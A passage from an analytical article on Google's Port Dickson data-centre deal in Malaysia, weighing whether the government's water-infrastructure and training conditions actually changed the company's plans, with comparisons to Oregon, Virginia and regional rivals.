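The 10.9 billion gallons come to about 113 MLD worldwide. Port Dickson's 48.75 MLD would equal more than two-fifths of that, although some of the water supplied to a cooling tower is drained off and doesn't count as consumed. Google is therefore either planning for enormous growth or reserving far more water than it expects to use soon. Either would give it a reason to pay for the plant without pressure from Malaysia.

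### The same arrangement in Oregon

The closest precedent is in The Dalles, a city of about 16,200 people in Oregon where Google has had data centres since 2006. When Google wanted to add two more, it agreed to pay for public waterworks and hand them over to the city. The city's *Infrastructure Agreement* (2021) records that Google's companies would not risk their capital without assurances about water and sewerage. They took on eight of nine projects, and the city became responsible for owning, running and maintaining all of them. In return, the city promised an adequate supply "within its reasonable ability to do so".

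Google's contribution was worth about US$28.5 million, according to *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026). It included a system that stores surplus treated water underground for the dry months. Google transferred the system to the city in October 2025, along with groundwater rights. Together, they should give the city another 100 million gallons a year, or about 1 million litres a day (MLD). A Google manager told Columbia Gorge News that this water would be left over after supplying the new data centres.

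The city, in turn, let Google count some of the construction costs towards its development charges and agreed not to recover the cost of those works from Google again through water rates. The day after the council approved the agreement, Google signed another that gave it large tax breaks. The mayor said the two "were closely related". Google's water use in The Dalles grew from 104 million gallons in 2012 to 434 million in 2024, about a third of the city's consumption. The city's plan forecasts that residential water rates will rise 99% by 2036, so having a company pay for waterworks doesn't guarantee low water rates.

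Google has accepted a narrower duty in Virginia, where a water utility made it pay for the infrastructure to supply its new data centre so that existing customers would not have to (WSLS's *Western Virginia Water Authority planning ahead as Google builds new data center* (2025)). The county is paying most of the cost of developing new water sources for the wider area.

Google had agreed to public ownership of waterworks in Oregon more than three years before the Port Dickson contract, which weakens Anwar's suggestion that Malaysia extracted something unusual. But these cases also show that local authorities can secure real commitments by putting them in a contract while the company still needs something from them. Negeri Sembilan may have done the same. Its deal looks better than Oregon's in one respect, based on the published evidence, because Google says it is not seeking tax breaks in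 Malaysia.

### Could Google have cooled the campus without water?

Google had air cooling as an alternative to building waterworks. Its new data centre at Horndal in Sweden will use air cooling, after residents worried about a nearby lake, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*. Google says it considers water cooling only where local water resources are "healthy and resilient".

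But water cooling saves money. Google estimates that in many places it reduces a data centre's energy use by about 10% compared with air cooling. A campus that drew 1,000 MW with water cooling would need about 1,110 MW without it. At 45 sen per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost roughly RM440 million a year. Google would save about RM94 million a year by not buying its share of the plant's water at Selangor's tariff, so air cooling would cost it almost RM350 million a year more overall.

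On those figures, RM651 million of waterworks would pay for themselves in about two years at full load, or eight years at a quarter load. The saving could well be smaller in Malaysia, because humid air slows evaporation and newer chips need less chilling. Even if the saving were half as large, the waterworks would still be a sensible investment for a campus Google expects to run for decades.

### How easily could Google have gone elsewhere?

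The day after Google announced its US$15 billion investment, Anwar said the company had chosen Malaysia only after assessing several other countries, including some in ASEAN (The Star). His account is believable, since any company spending so much would compare sites, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. Anwar also had a reason to mention the competition, since it made the investment look like a victory.

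Malaysia was in a strong bargaining position. It has more than half of the data-centre capacity under construction in a group of Southeast Asian countries that includes Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam, according to The Jakarta Post's *Google unveils $15b data center investment in Malaysia* (2026). With so many developers competing for power and water, the government could risk losing some of them. But Google was harder to replace than a typical applicant, because few companies can spend US$15 billion in two years.

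Google's main alternatives in the region offer different terms:

- **Singapore** rations new capacity. In a pilot round that opened in 2022, its government required a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower and chose four proposals, with about 80 MW between them. Developers also need the usual fire-safety and building approvals, which Bird & Bird's *Singapore* describes.
- **Thailand** has competed mainly on tax, with exemptions from corporate income tax of up to eight years for data centres. Google committed US$1 billion to a data centre and cloud region there in 2024.
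- **Indonesia** has a large home market, and a 2019 regulation requires public bodies to keep most of their data in the country. Private companies have more freedom to store theirs abroad.

Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia are not known to make foreign data-centre companies build public waterworks, but they would not necessarily have been cheaper for Google. Singapore had no room for a campus on the scale of Port Dickson. Thailand and Indonesia had more land, but a tax exemption is worth little if a site has to wait years for electricity. None of these governments is known to have published an offer to Google, so it is impossible to say how much Malaysia could have demanded before Google went elsewhere.

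Anwar said reliable power was one of Google's key considerations, which is plausible given the sums involved. If Google had spent US$5 billion on a campus and had to wait a year for electricity, the delay would cost it about US$400 million at an 8% cost of capital, more than twice its total water contribution. A country with dependable power can therefore ask for quite a lot of water infrastructure before it loses the investor.

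### What a condition can achieve

Suppose Malaysia is worth US$300 million more to an investor than the next-best site. A condition that costs US$400 million will drive the investor away. A condition that requires only what the investor already planned changes nothing. But if a condition costs US$100 million, the investor will still come, and Malaysia will get something it would not otherwise have had. A government that doesn't know the investor's alternatives can't easily tell how much it can ask for.

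Google's bargaining position at Port Dickson weakened during 2026 as construction went ahead. Gamuda won a building contract there in April (Yaacob, 2026, *Gamuda bags RM1.72 bil contract to build hyperscale data centre*) and two more worth RM3.57 billion in August (EdgeProp, 2026, *Gamuda wins RM3.57b contracts to build two hyperscale data centres*), all very probably for Google. But the plant's capacity in Google's announcement was the same as in January 2025, so there is no sign that Malaysia used its stronger position to get a bigger plant.

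Higher electricity prices could cost Google much more than the water condition. On 1 December Anwar said the government was considering charging data centres and multinationals higher tariffs than households. For a campus drawing 1,000 MW all year, each extra sen per kilowatt-hour would add about RM88 million to the annual bill, and within eight years that would add up to more than the entire water contract. Investors who expect several such increases after they build may keep their first campus in Malaysia but choose another country for the next.

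### What Malaysia probably gained

The water condition probably secured something extra, but worth much less than the full US$160 million. Without any condition, Google would most likely have built a plant for its own campus, with some storage. The most likely gain is the public share of the water, worth about US$40 million if Gamuda's split still holds. That is less than 0.3% of the US$15 billion investment, far too little to drive Google away. The gain would be larger if the state had persuaded Google to pay for a reservoir that the state would otherwise have built with public money.

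State ownership is weaker evidence of successful bargaining, given what Google had already accepted in Oregon. The state government also deserves at least as much credit as Anwar, because its own company signed the earliest known document reserving water for the public. The best evidence for Anwar's version would be a pre-May 2025 record showing that Google wanted a smaller plant or no reservoir, and that he or the state insisted on more.

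Training looks much more like a condition that was easy for Google to meet. Google (2023) announced a partnership with the Malaysian government that included AI skills more than two years before Anwar made training a prerequisite. In November 2026 it pledged 800,000 training places, a much faster pace than before, and pressure from Anwar may have contributed. But Google had also just announced a far larger investment, and it benefits when more people can use its products.

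On 1 December, after Google had made its pledge, Anwar asked for something more demanding. While discussing the need for engineers and data scientists, he suggested that companies train 600 people in the first year and 1,500 in the second, perhaps through programmes run by TNB with Google. If Google agreed to train that many engineers, it would be much better evidence that Malaysia had changed the company's plans than another large number of short courses.
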